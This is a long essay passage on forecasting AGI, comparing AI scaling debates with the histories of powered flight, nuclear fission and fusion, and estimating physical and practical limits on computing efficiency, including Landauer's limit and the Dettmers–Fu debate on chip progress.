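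Gains that shrink as effort grows would suggest that AI progress is like climbing a tree to reach the moon. METR's measure does not show this, since time horizons were still doubling every few months in November 2026. Success that does not carry over to tasks the developers did not train for would be another sign, but the evidence is mostly against that too. OpenAI described its gold-medal model of 2025 as a general reasoning system rather than one built for mathematics. ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles released in March 2025, tests whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. The leading models scored in the low single digits at first, and one passed 80% in February 2026.

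The clearest sign would be a necessary ability that stays flat while everything else improves. The critics have a better case here, since METR found weak results on designing new tests of AI, and Naam found them on everyday company work. These abilities are behind, but they have improved. LeCun's prediction is harder to check, partly because the approach he was criticising has changed. The models of 2026 reason for long periods, use tools and learn from trial and error in training. If they succeed, he could fairly say that his prediction was about a different approach.

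The results of 2025 and 2026 make it unlikely that language models are close to their limit on work that a program can check. These results are much weaker evidence about work that depends on judgement, where there are few measurements and progress has been slower.

### Who calls AGI an engineering problem

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that his company was "confident we know how to build AGI". He gave his reasons a month later, writing that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that this relation has held over many orders of magnitude, so spending more money brings predictable gains. Altman has a commercial interest in investors believing this.

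Altman's rule has the same mathematical form as the rocket equation, in which speed depends on the logarithm of the mass ratio. In both, each equal gain multiplies the required input by the same factor. But Kennedy's advisers knew they needed 12.5 km/s. Nobody knows what value on Altman's scale corresponds to AGI, or whether a single scale covers all the abilities people include in it. The rule therefore implies that spending more will help, but it can't be used to calculate how much spending AGI would require.

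Other people who build these systems think some science is still missing. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival company, said in November 2025 that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research. He doubted a hundred times more computation would transform everything. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. They answered before most of the advances described here, and "current approaches" now includes methods that were new or did not exist at the time.

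## Powered flight, nuclear fission and nuclear fusion

Kennedy's engineers knew in 1961 roughly how to reach the Moon. Inventors trying to build aeroplanes around 1900 and physicists hoping to use atomic energy in the 1930s had no such plan, and eminent scientists doubted that anyone would succeed. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903, and the first nuclear reactor ran in December 1942. Power stations that fuse hydrogen are also physically possible, but nobody has built one after more than seventy years of work.

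### Why Kelvin and Newcomb doubted flight

In December 1896, the physicist Lord Kelvin declined to join Britain's Aeronautical Society, writing that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning". He gave no reasons. Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* begins with a different quote, in which Kelvin supposedly declared in 1895 that heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible. Those words have no known authentic source, according to Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Baron William Thomson Kelvin*.

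In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), the American astronomer Simon Newcomb imagined two flying machines of the same design, one twice as large as the other in every dimension. The larger machine weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area, and Newcomb reckoned that its engine would be less than eight times as powerful. He concluded that the smallest machine would fly first, and that it would be built by a watchmaker and carry nothing heavier than an insect. Birds seemed to be evidence for this, since even the condor weighs much less than a man.

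His scaling argument was correct, but it didn't rule out an aeroplane. The lift of a wing is

$$L = k\,V^2 S\,C_L$$

where *V* is the speed, *S* is the wing area, *k* is a constant for air, and *C<sub>L</sub>* is the lift coefficient, which depends on the wing's shape and angle. The larger machine needs eight times the lift from four times the area, so *V*² has to double, and the machine has to fly 41% faster. Drag grows in proportion to weight if the shape and angle stay the same, so the engine must supply 8 × 1.41, or 11.3, times the power. Large aircraft therefore need more power per kilogram than small ones, which is a demand on engine builders rather than a law against flying.

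Newcomb also thought an aeroplane would need a new metal. He asked for a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick that weighed no more than a ton and was as stiff as a board. An aluminium sheet of that size would weigh about a ton, but no sheet that thin is stiff. The Wrights avoided the problem by stretching cloth over wooden frames and bracing the two wings with struts and wires, much as engineers brace a railway bridge.

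Some of the evidence against him already existed, because machines far heavier than insects had flown. The National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have* reports that the German engineer Otto Lilienthal made glides of up to about 750 feet in the 1890s, and that a large steam-driven model by Samuel Langley, another astronomer, flew twice in 1896.

In October 1903, less than two months before the Wrights flew, Newcomb asked how a pilot could ever land. Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) reprints the passage. Newcomb argued that an aeroplane stays up only because it is moving, so a pilot who slows down must fall, and that tilting the wings further would increase the air resistance. In fact, pilots do tilt the wings further to land, by raising the nose. This increases the lift coefficient, *C<sub>L</sub>*, which keeps the aircraft up at a lower speed, and the extra resistance helps it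 slow down.

Newcomb's best-known claim was that "no possible combination of known substances, known forms of machines" and known forces would allow practical flight over long distances. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* recalled this claim after he had been proved wrong. But in the same month as his question about landing, he also wrote that the natural forces needed to fly between continents would probably be discovered in the twentieth century. He was wrong to think that flight had to wait for such a discovery.

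### What the Wrights measured

Powered flight required control as well as a powerful engine. In 1894 the inventor Hiram Maxim tested a four-ton machine with two 180-horsepower steam engines. It rose a few inches off its rails and crashed. Maxim and most of his rivals had given little thought to steering in the air. Wilbur Wright, who made bicycles with his brother Orville in Dayton, Ohio, assumed that the car industry would produce a light enough engine and worked on control first. In 1899 he noticed that buzzards twist the tips of their wings to keep their balance, and he designed a glider whose pilot could twist its wings by pulling on wires.

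The control system worked, but the wings of the 1901 glider produced only a third of the lift the brothers had calculated, according to NASA. Wilbur knew more about the problem than almost anyone alive, yet he later recalled telling Orville that year that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers made their first powered flight about two years later, in 1903.

The error was partly in *k*. Engineers had used a value of 0.005, for pounds, square feet and miles per hour, since John Smeaton's work on windmills in the eighteenth century. The Wrights calculated from their own flights that it should be about 0.0033. This correction reduces the predicted lift by a third, but the prediction is still twice the lift that the glider produced. The brothers suspected Lilienthal's table of lift coefficients, but *Kitty Hawk in a Box* reports that the table was largely correct. It was for a wing of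 a different shape from theirs.

The Wright brothers built a wind tunnel from a box and a fan to find out how their own wings would perform. Between September and December 1901 they tested between 100 and 200 small metal wings, then measured about 30 in detail, changing one feature at a time. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission credits them with the first tables from which anyone could design an aeroplane that would fly. They used the results to design their 1902 glider and the propellers of the 1903 machine, whose engine produced only about 12 horsepower.

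Langley had government money and believed he only had to enlarge his successful model. His full-size machine fell into the Potomac River on 7 October 1903. Two days later the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years to develop, but the Wrights flew 69 days after the article appeared.

### Moonshine and the missing neutrons

Physicists knew that atoms contained a great deal of energy long before they could use it. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radium keeps itself slightly warmer than its surroundings, and newspapers claimed that an ounce of it could drive a car around the world. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) follows such hopes over the next thirty years. Radium engines never appeared, because radium gives off its energy over centuries and nobody could speed up its decay.

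On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told the annual meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who thought physicists could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine. The Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) left out the qualification and reported that experiments had proved hopes of using atomic energy to be moonshine. Rutherford also left it out elsewhere in the speech, when he said that people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy on a commercial scale.

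His main reason was an energy balance. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei in his laboratory by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 MeV, far more than the proton's energy. But only about one in a billion protons at 0.25 MeV split a nucleus, so the experimenters used roughly 250 million MeV to release 17 MeV.

Rutherford had also told a friend not to worry about runaway atomic disintegration, because if it were feasible it would have happened long ago on such an old planet. In 1972 French scientists discovered that a milder version had happened about two billion years ago, when uranium deposits at Oklo, in Gabon, worked as natural reactors.

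Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled from Germany to London, read about the speech in *The Times*. He realised that the energy balance would be different for neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would produce the neutrons it needed to continue. One split would lead to two, then four, and after about 81 doublings every atom in a kilogram of a heavy element such as uranium would have split.

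Szilard did not know which element would do this, or whether any would. He suspected beryllium, partly because physicists were using a wrong value for the mass of helium. His 1934 patent also relied on clusters of neutrons that nobody had observed. He tried and failed to raise £2,000 to test the elements one by one. A physicist at the time could have correctly rejected most of the patent's details.

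That same year, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and split some of the atoms, but they thought they had made new, heavier elements. Nobody recognised fission until the end of 1938, when the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that uranium they had bombarded contained barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon worked out that the nucleus was splitting and releasing about 200 MeV.

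Physicists still did not know whether each split released enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. In early 1939 Szilard's colleague Isidor Rabi asked Fermi about the chances of a chain reaction, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" When Rabi pressed him, Fermi said he meant a remote possibility, about 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, treats Fermi's first answer as intuition without a physical argument. His 10% estimate was somewhat more reasonable than this suggests, because nobody had counted the neutrons yet and events with a probability of 10% do sometimes happen.

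Within a few months, teams in New York and Paris had found that splitting a nucleus releases more than one neutron on average. On 2 December 1942, Fermi's team started the first reactor, in Chicago. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* says that Szilard's concept worked the first time anyone tried it. That is true of the chain reaction, though an attempt with beryllium would have failed.

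### Fusion, always some decades away

In 1920 the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington suggested that stars shine by fusing hydrogen into helium. Four hydrogen atoms have a mass of 4.032 units, and Eddington took a helium atom to be 4, so about 0.8% of the mass turns into energy (the modern figure is 0.7%). Two years later Francis Aston, who had measured the masses, said that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back. Physicists therefore knew how much energy fusion could yield a century before any laboratory got more energy out of fusion fuel than it put in.

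The Sun proves that fusion can release energy steadily, but it is a poor model for a power station. Its core produces less than 300 watts per cubic metre, about as much as a compost heap, and only the Sun's enormous gravity holds the hot gas together. A power station needs thousands of times as much power from each cubic metre. Most designs heat deuterium and tritium, heavy forms of hydrogen that fuse more easily than ordinary hydrogen, to over 100 million degrees, compared with about 15 million in the Sun's core.

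In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out how well a reactor must hold its heat. In a later form, his condition for fuel that keeps itself hot is roughly

$$n\,T\,\tau \geq 3 \times 10^{21}\ \text{keV s/m}^3$$

where *n* is the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre, *T* is the temperature expressed as an energy, and *τ* is the time the fuel would take to lose its heat. Experiments that confine the fuel with magnets raised this product about ten-thousandfold between the late 1960s and the late 1990s, when the Japanese machine JT-60U reached about half the target. Progress then largely stopped for two decades, because the next step required a much larger and more expensive machine.

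Forecasters repeatedly expected a fusion power station within a few decades. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would learn to control fusion within twenty years. In 1958 British researchers thought they had produced fusion in a machine called ZETA, and Cockcroft, by then head of the laboratory, spoke of commercial power in about twenty years. Within months, the researchers withdrew the claim that ZETA had produced fusion. In 1980 the US Congress passed a law setting a goal of a demonstration plant around 2000.

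Supporters of fusion reply that these dates depended on money. A 1976 US government plan set out several budgets. The largest was meant to lead to a demonstration plant by about 1990, while the planners expected the smallest never to lead to one. By the late 1980s, actual spending had fallen below the smallest budget. But money doesn't explain all the delay. The National Ignition Facility in California, which cost about $3.5 billion, was supposed to achieve ignition by 2012 but took ten years longer.

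It succeeded on 5 December 2022. Its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to a small capsule of fuel, and fusion released 3.15 megajoules. That gain of 1.5 leaves out the roughly 300 megajoules of electricity that the lasers drew from the grid and the loss in turning heat into electricity. At 40% efficiency, 3.15 megajoules of heat would give about 1.3 megajoules of electricity, less than half a percent of what the lasers used. A power station would also have to fire about ten times a second, whereas the facility fires about once a day. By April 2025 its physicists had raised the yield to 8.6 megajoules, and newer lasers waste much less electricity.

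As of 2026, no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid. ITER, a magnetic fusion machine that an international partnership is building in France, plans to start using deuterium and tritium in 2039. Private companies are aiming for earlier dates. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, in Massachusetts, at first hoped to have its test machine running in 2025 but now plans to start it in 2027. Helion, in Washington state, has agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from 2028.

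### Clarke's two failures

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke divided mistaken denials that a technology is possible into two types. The first is a failure of nerve, in which forecasters have all the relevant facts but refuse to accept what follows from them, and Newcomb was one of his examples. The second is a failure of imagination, in which forecasters reason correctly from what they know but do not allow for the most important fact being still undiscovered. Clarke put Rutherford in this group because in 1933 nobody knew of a nuclear reaction that could sustain itself.

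Forecasters can guard against a failure of nerve by doing the calculation and looking at what already works. A failure of imagination is much harder to detect in advance, and anyone can accuse a sceptic of it. Even the inventor of a perpetual motion machine believes that the experts have missed an important fact. Imaginative forecasters can also be too pessimistic. Newcomb discussed the possibility of controlling gravity but underestimated what could be built from wood, wire and cloth.

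### The denials people forget

People usually collect denials like these to show that experts are too quick to call things impossible, but such collections tend to leave out correct denials, which make worse stories. Newcomb's 1901 article contains several correct ones. He pointed out that mathematicians had proved it impossible to square the circle by the ancient rules. He mocked a Congress-funded expedition to Texas that tried to make rain by setting off dynamite in the sky. He also doubted that airships would ever routinely carry passengers and freight, and apart from a few years of Zeppelin services they never have.

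People also forget failed projects. In 1951 President Juan Perón announced that Argentina had achieved controlled fusion on an island in Patagonia, but his own investigators found the following year that it had not. The United States spent about $1 billion on a nuclear-powered bomber before cancelling it in 1961. In 1989 two chemists in Utah said they had produced fusion in a jar at room temperature, and the physicists who called this impossible are much less famous than Kelvin.

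A made-up example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose experts deny 100 things and are wrong about 5 of them. If people remember 90% of the wrong denials and 1% of the correct ones, they remember 4.5 wrong and 0.95 correct. About 83% of the denials they remember are wrong, although the experts were right 95% of the time. To find the real share of wrong denials, someone would have to collect denials without knowing how they turned out.

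### The brain as an existence proof

The human brain has the same role in debates about AGI as birds had in debates about flight. It runs on about 20 watts and, as Erdil argued, shows that human-level performance is possible. This argument does not depend on forecasters' track records, so the bias towards memorable mistakes does not affect it.

One objection, made by the physicist Roger Penrose in 1989, is that human understanding relies on physics that no computer can reproduce. Few researchers agree, and even if he were right, engineers might one day build a different kind of machine that used the same physics. A better objection is that an existence proof may cover only part of the goal. Bullets showed that an object could travel faster than sound, but not that an aircraft could, and the condor showed that something heavier than air could fly, but not that it could carry a man. The brain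 is a more complete proof because it already performs the tasks in question, though it needs years of experience in a body and among other people to learn them.

The brain is also only a partial guide to how to build AI. Wilbur Wright learned how to balance an aircraft by watching buzzards, but inventors who copied the flapping of birds failed. AI researchers borrowed the idea of connecting simple units in a network from the brain, then trained those networks with a procedure that brains probably do not use.

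An existence proof gives even less guidance about dates. Birds had been flying for over 100 million years before people achieved powered flight in 1903, and brains were as good an existence proof in 1956, when AI researchers held their founding workshop, as they are today. A fact that holds throughout the wait cannot show when the wait will end. Before flight and fission succeeded, researchers gained specific knowledge, such as how much lift a particular wing produced or how many neutrons a split nucleus released. Even then, Wilbur Wright and Fermi misjudged how close they were to success.

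The roboticist Rodney Brooks uses aviation to argue that human-level AI is a long way off. *An Analogy For The State Of AI* compares AI research from 1956 onwards to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, to the engine that made powered flight possible. Brooks expects this technology to transform the world, as aeroplanes did. But he compares human-level intelligence to the Moon, which people could reach only by inventing the rocket, not by improving the aeroplane.

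Brooks adds that nobody knows how deep the "gravity well" is. A rocket would need twice the speed to reach orbit from a planet with the Earth's density and twice its diameter. The rocket equation gives the mass ratio needed to reach orbit with the best chemical fuel, ignoring air resistance, as about 6 from the Earth, 35 from a planet twice as wide, and 1,200 from one four times as wide. If AGI is like this, underestimating its difficulty by a factor of two could make a plan hopeless.

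Brooks admits that he held his view first and found the analogy afterwards. A reader of his essay also objected that there is nothing useful between the Earth and the Moon, but many useful abilities between today's AI and human-level intelligence. The objection is a good one because developers can test and sell each of those abilities. Since Brooks wrote in about 2020, deep learning has produced systems that prove theorems mathematicians could not. He could reply that these systems are only better aeroplanes, but the analogy provides no way to tell whether a new system is an aeroplane or a rocket.

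The research group AI Impacts has observed that the first version of a breakthrough technology is usually terrible. The Wrights' first flight lasted 12 seconds and covered 120 feet. Fermi's reactor produced half a watt on its first day. If AGI follows this pattern, the first system might be slow, unreliable and expensive, which would give people some time to prepare.

This pattern is an impression rather than a rigorous finding, and the atomic bomb is a clear exception. Its fuel was so scarce that the designers had to make the first device useful, whereas inventors of lasers could start by building bad ones. AI is closer to the laser in this respect, since developers release new models every few months. However, the examples come mostly from technologies that arrived suddenly. Computers and mobile phones improved step by step, and AI may do the same.

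## Physical limits on computing

Forecasters cannot infer from the brain how much better than people a machine could be. Some have therefore looked for an upper limit in the laws of physics that apply to every computer, including those that run AI systems.

Some of these limits are too remote to matter. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated from quantum mechanics that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many AI developers bought in 2023 and 2024, performs about 10^15. The speed of light is a tighter constraint. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) notes that light travels only 16 centimetres during one tick of an H100's clock, so parts that exchange data at every step have to sit close together. But tightly packed parts are hard to cool. The physical limit AI forecasters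 use most is about heat.

### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit of information. A box with one molecule in it, which Leo Szilard had used in a 1929 thought experiment, shows why. A partition divides the box in half, and the bit is 0 if the molecule is on the left and 1 if it is on the right. Erasing the bit means resetting it to 0, whatever it was before. Someone who doesn't know where the molecule is can do this by removing the partition, which lets the molecule move through the whole box, and then pushing a piston in from the right until only the left half remains.

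The molecule keeps hitting the piston, so the push takes work. In a volume *v*, a gas of one molecule has a pressure of *kT*/*v*, where *T* is the temperature measured from absolute zero and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per degree. The work needed to halve a box of volume *V* is therefore

$$W = \int_{V/2}^{V} \frac{kT}{v}\,dv = kT \ln 2$$

The molecule ends up no hotter than it started, so all this energy leaves the box as heat. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the heat comes to 2.87 × 10^-21 joules. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the physics and economics of AI, uses the same figure.

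A better mechanism would not reduce the heat from erasing a bit below *kT* ln 2. A bit that could be either 0 or 1 has an entropy of *k* ln 2, and a bit that is certainly 0 has none. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much as the bit loses. Cooling the computer doesn't help, at least on Earth. At a tenth of room temperature, each erasure gives off a tenth of the heat, but even an ideal refrigerator would use all the energy saved to move that heat into room-temperature surroundings. In 2012, physicists in France and Germany tested the limit by using a laser trap to move a tiny glass bead between two positions. The slower they made the erasure, the closer the average heat came to *kT* ln 2.

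### Operations per joule

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the research organisation describes as a rough note, uses Landauer's limit to estimate how efficient chips could become. Under this limit, one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and outputs 8, a loss of 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. That allows 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. The best chips of early 2025 managed about 10^13, which leaves room for a 3-million-fold improvement, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

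The figure of 10 bits is optimistic, because a real circuit creates and discards many intermediate results. Ho and colleagues estimate that even a 4-bit operation switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors. If each switch erases about one bit, the headroom shrinks:

| Bits erased per operation | Maximum operations per joule | Headroom over 10^13 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 × 10^19 | 6.5 orders of magnitude |
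| 100 | 3 × 10^18 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10^17 | 4.5 |

Reliable computing takes even more energy. The chance that heat flips a bit held by an energy *E* is roughly e^(−*E*/*kT*). At Landauer's minimum that chance is one half, which would make the bit useless. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and nearly 2 billion clock ticks per second, so there are about 10^20 chances per second for heat to cause an error. Keeping errors below one per second takes an energy of about 46 *kT*, or 67 times Landauer's minimum. Present chips lose the stored energy each time they switch. If future chips do too, the possible gain in efficiency shrinks by another 1.8 orders of magnitude.

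*Photons = Tokens* gives a far larger gap, a factor of 10^19, because it counts the bits in a language model's output rather than the operations that produce it. The output consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the paper assigns each token about 12 bits. Erasing 12 bits takes at least 3.4 × 10^-20 joules, so the gap implies that producing a token now takes about a third of a joule. But a model that uses 100 billion parameters performs about 200 billion operations per token. At 10 erasures each, these operations would require at least 6 × 10^-9 joules, which reduces the gap to about 60 million. The remaining factor of about 10^11 comes from treating almost all of the model's computation as avoidable. No known law requires 200 billion operations to produce a good token, though nobody knows how to do it with only 12 erasures.

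### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and a computer can in principle calculate without erasing anything. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Three different pairs of inputs produce 0, so when the gate outputs 0, it erases information about which pair it received. The Toffoli gate, which the computer scientist Tommaso Toffoli described in 1980, has three inputs and three outputs. It passes the first two bits through unchanged and flips the third if both of them are 1. Each combination of outputs comes from exactly one combination of inputs, so the gate erases no information. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two.

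A computer built from reversible gates fills up with leftover bits, and erasing them would dissipate the energy the gates had saved. Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett found a way to avoid this in 1973. The computer runs the program, copies the answer, and then runs the program backwards, which returns the rest of its memory to its starting state. This takes extra memory and about twice as many steps, but leaves only the answer to erase.

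Reversible computing also has to be slow. A chip stores a 1 by charging a small part of a circuit. If it does this abruptly through a resistance *R*, it wastes ½*CV*², where *C* is the capacitance and *V* the voltage. If it raises the voltage gradually over a time *t*, it wastes only about

$$\frac{RC}{t}\,CV^2$$

so taking twice as long halves the waste. A computer that runs at a hundredth of the speed needs a hundred times as many chips to do the same work. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) makes a related point about ordinary computing, which is that a device can reach Landauer's limit only if it stays in equilibrium throughout. Any computation that finishes in a finite time therefore costs more.

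### A lower ceiling for present chips

Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI asked how far the current type of chip could improve if engineers kept the same basic design. They left out reversible logic, which would require a substantial redesign, and chips that compute with light or inside memory.

The estimated limit depends on two main uses of energy. Each transistor switch takes 10 to 350 times Landauer's minimum energy, mostly for reliability. Charging and discharging the wires between transistors also takes energy, and the wires' capacitance per centimetre barely changed between 2007 and 2022. In the middle of the estimated ranges, switches and wires each use about 5 × 10^-17 joules per 4-bit operation. A simulation over the full ranges gave a best estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule, uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction.

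The lower ceiling is about 200 times the efficiency of an H100, after correcting for the H100's 16-bit numbers. The efficiency of graphics chips (GPUs), which most AI runs on, had been doubling every 2.7 years. At that pace, GPUs would reach this ceiling in about 21 years, whereas an improvement of 6.5 orders of magnitude would take 58. The lower ceiling is a practical limit, because a different design could pass it.

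### Software and chip production

Forethought expects more room for improvement in software than in chips. A human brain performs about 10^24 operations while a person grows up and learns. In March 2025 Forethought assumed that training a future GPT-6 would take 10^29 operations, so a method as efficient as human learning would save 5 orders of magnitude. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's might save another 4 to 10, for a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

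This estimate is much weaker than the one for chips. The 10^29 figure was projected from the growth between earlier models, and for every factor of ten it is too high, the estimate loses an order of magnitude. The calculation also assumes that an operation in a trained GPT-6 is as useful as one in the brain. Above all, the 4 to 10 extra orders of magnitude come from a judgement about how badly people learn, not from a law of physics, so the result is a guess about a very distant engineering goal.

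For chip production, Forethought started from its estimate that AI uses 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. That share could grow a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could raise energy capture about 3,000-fold, for a total of about five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the Sun's light would add nine more. The Sun's output is well known, so these numbers are more reliable, but they leave out every human constraint. People now use about 20 terawatts, and 3,000 times as much would be more than half of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface.

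Adding the three gives 23 orders of magnitude of effective compute on Earth, or 32 with the whole Sun. Using 4.5 orders for chips and 9 for software instead gives 18 or 19 on Earth. Both totals far exceed anything AI has used so far.

### Chips and the brain

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, as orders of magnitude more efficient than current AI. Whether the brain is that much more efficient than computer hardware depends on how much computation it does. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith compared several ways of estimating how much computing power would match the brain. Most estimates fell between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second. Carlsmith thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 below 10%.

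If the brain performs 10^15 operations per second on 20 watts, it performs 5 × 10^13 per joule, about five times as many as a chip that manages 10^13. The chip is 20 times as efficient as the brain at the bottom of the range, 10^13 operations per second, and the brain is 500 times as efficient as the chip at the top, 10^17. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, rules out the very highest estimates. At body temperature, 20 watts is enough for at most 7 × 10^21 erasures per second, so if each operation erases ten bits, the brain cannot reach 10^21 operations per second.

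The brain has a clearer lead in storage. It has at least 10^14 connections between neurons, and storing one byte for each would fill the memory of 1,250 H100s. The brain also learns on very little energy. At 20 watts, it uses 3.5 megawatt-hours in twenty years. Meta reported using 31 million chip-hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, which comes to about 21,600 megawatt-hours at full power, enough to run about 6,000 brains for the same twenty years. However, Meta had to train the model only once and can copy it without repeating the training.

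### Dettmers's case against AGI

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the hardware behind AI has almost stopped improving. In December 2025 he published the essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. He still accepts that AI is useful, and a month later, in *Use Agents or Be Left Behind?*, he urged readers to learn to work with AI agents.

Dettmers's argument starts with the time and energy needed to move data. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but the numbers still have to travel from memory to where the chip uses them, and large memories are slow because they are further away. Dettmers says that a manufacturer could easily build a chip with enormous arithmetic power, but the memory could not supply data fast enough. Figures collected by Ho and colleagues support his argument. A 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule),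 while fetching a 16-bit number from separate memory chips takes about 80 picojoules, over 500 times as much. Companies reduce the energy used per user by serving many users at once, so that the chip fetches each number once and uses it for all of them.

Dettmers also argues that GPU performance per dollar stopped improving much in about 2018. Since then, manufacturers have relied on improvements they can make only once, such as faster memory, special circuits for multiplying matrices, and numbers with fewer bits. Numbers have gone from 32 bits to 16, 8 and now 4, and Dettmers, who researches this technique, thinks going lower would gain little. He expects that in 2026 or 2027 engineers will run out of ways to improve how they connect the chips.

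Dettmers, like Altman, thinks each equal gain in AI multiplies the resources required. While chips were improving quickly, developers could get those resources without spending much more. The last step in his argument is that spending now has to grow exponentially, which leaves "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling".

Dettmers calls further scaling "physically infeasible", but he doesn't derive a numerical limit from a law of physics. Most of the limits he describes are practical, though they could stop progress just as effectively. His conclusion about AGI also depends on his definition, which includes physical work, so an AI system that could do every desk job would not refute him. He thinks robots will have little effect because factories already use specialised machines and data about the physical world is expensive to collect. As a doctoral student, commenting online as tim_dettmers,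 he had also argued that silicon could never match the brain's density because it would overheat. That may be true, but a data centre can take up far more space than a brain, so it doesn't need the same density.

### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, answered a week later with *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. His main figures appear in *Research POV* (2025), a summary by Together AI, the cloud computing company where he is a vice president. Leading training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could perform, and models answering users often use less than 10%. Fu also pointed out that the models of 2025 had been trained on older hardware, so the effect of clusters of 100,000 or more of the newest chips was still to come.

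Using idle capacity can provide only a limited gain. A training run that uses 20% of its chips' capacity can become at most five times as efficient, and raising utilisation to 50%, which would be very good, would make it 2.5 times as efficient. This is another improvement that developers can make only once. Utilisation is low partly because chips wait for data, so Fu's figures also support Dettmers's first point.

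Dylan Patel, a chip analyst, is more optimistic. In *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, an interview published by Sequoia Capital, which invests in AI companies, he argues that engineers who design models, software and chips together can multiply several twofold gains into a hundredfold one. A hundredfold gain would take nearly seven doublings.

When the two men debated in January 2026, they agreed on more than their titles suggest (The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?*, 2026). Both thought that AI's effect depends on how people use it. Fu said that agents could already help write GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run a chip's arithmetic, which he considered one of the hardest tests for them.

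### How both arguments look after a year

Nvidia's specifications mostly support Dettmers's claim about chips. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule. Blackwell Ultra, the GPU in the GB300 systems that Nvidia began shipping in 2025, performs about 1.8 × 10^12, only a quarter more after three years. It reaches 10^13 with 4-bit numbers, so most of the advertised gain comes from using shorter numbers. It can fetch only about a fifth more data from memory per joule than the H100.

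Dettmers was less right that almost no improvements remained. In January 2026 Nvidia announced its next GPU, Rubin, with nearly three times the memory bandwidth of Blackwell Ultra. Dettmers had named better memory as one of the few improvements still to come, but this improvement is large, and it addresses the problem he considers most important. In November the research firm SemiAnalysis rated Amazon's Trainium3 chip above the GB300 on performance relative to total cost, which suggests that buyers are still getting more for their money.

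The models of 2026 fit Fu's expectations better than Dettmers's. Dettmers had suggested that Google's Gemini might mark the start of a plateau, but METR's time horizons kept doubling through 2026. The first of his "one, maybe two" years has passed without a plateau, and the second ends in December 2027. This progress doesn't show that Fu was right about the cause, because developers also improved their training methods and spent far more, and exponentially growing costs don't stop progress while someone is willing to pay them.

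### Power, chips and experiments

AI chips still cost far more than the electricity they use. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If chips became free but no more efficient, the price of computation could fall only by a factor of 11. The limits on energy efficiency will therefore matter more as hardware gets cheaper.

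Developers run short of electricity and chips before they reach the physical limits on computing. A data centre needs about two kilowatts for each Blackwell Ultra GPU, including cooling, so a site with half a million of them needs about a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor. A company may wait years for a grid connection of that size, and a new chip factory also takes years to build. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would be possible by 2030, and that electricity and chip manufacturing would be the tightest constraints.

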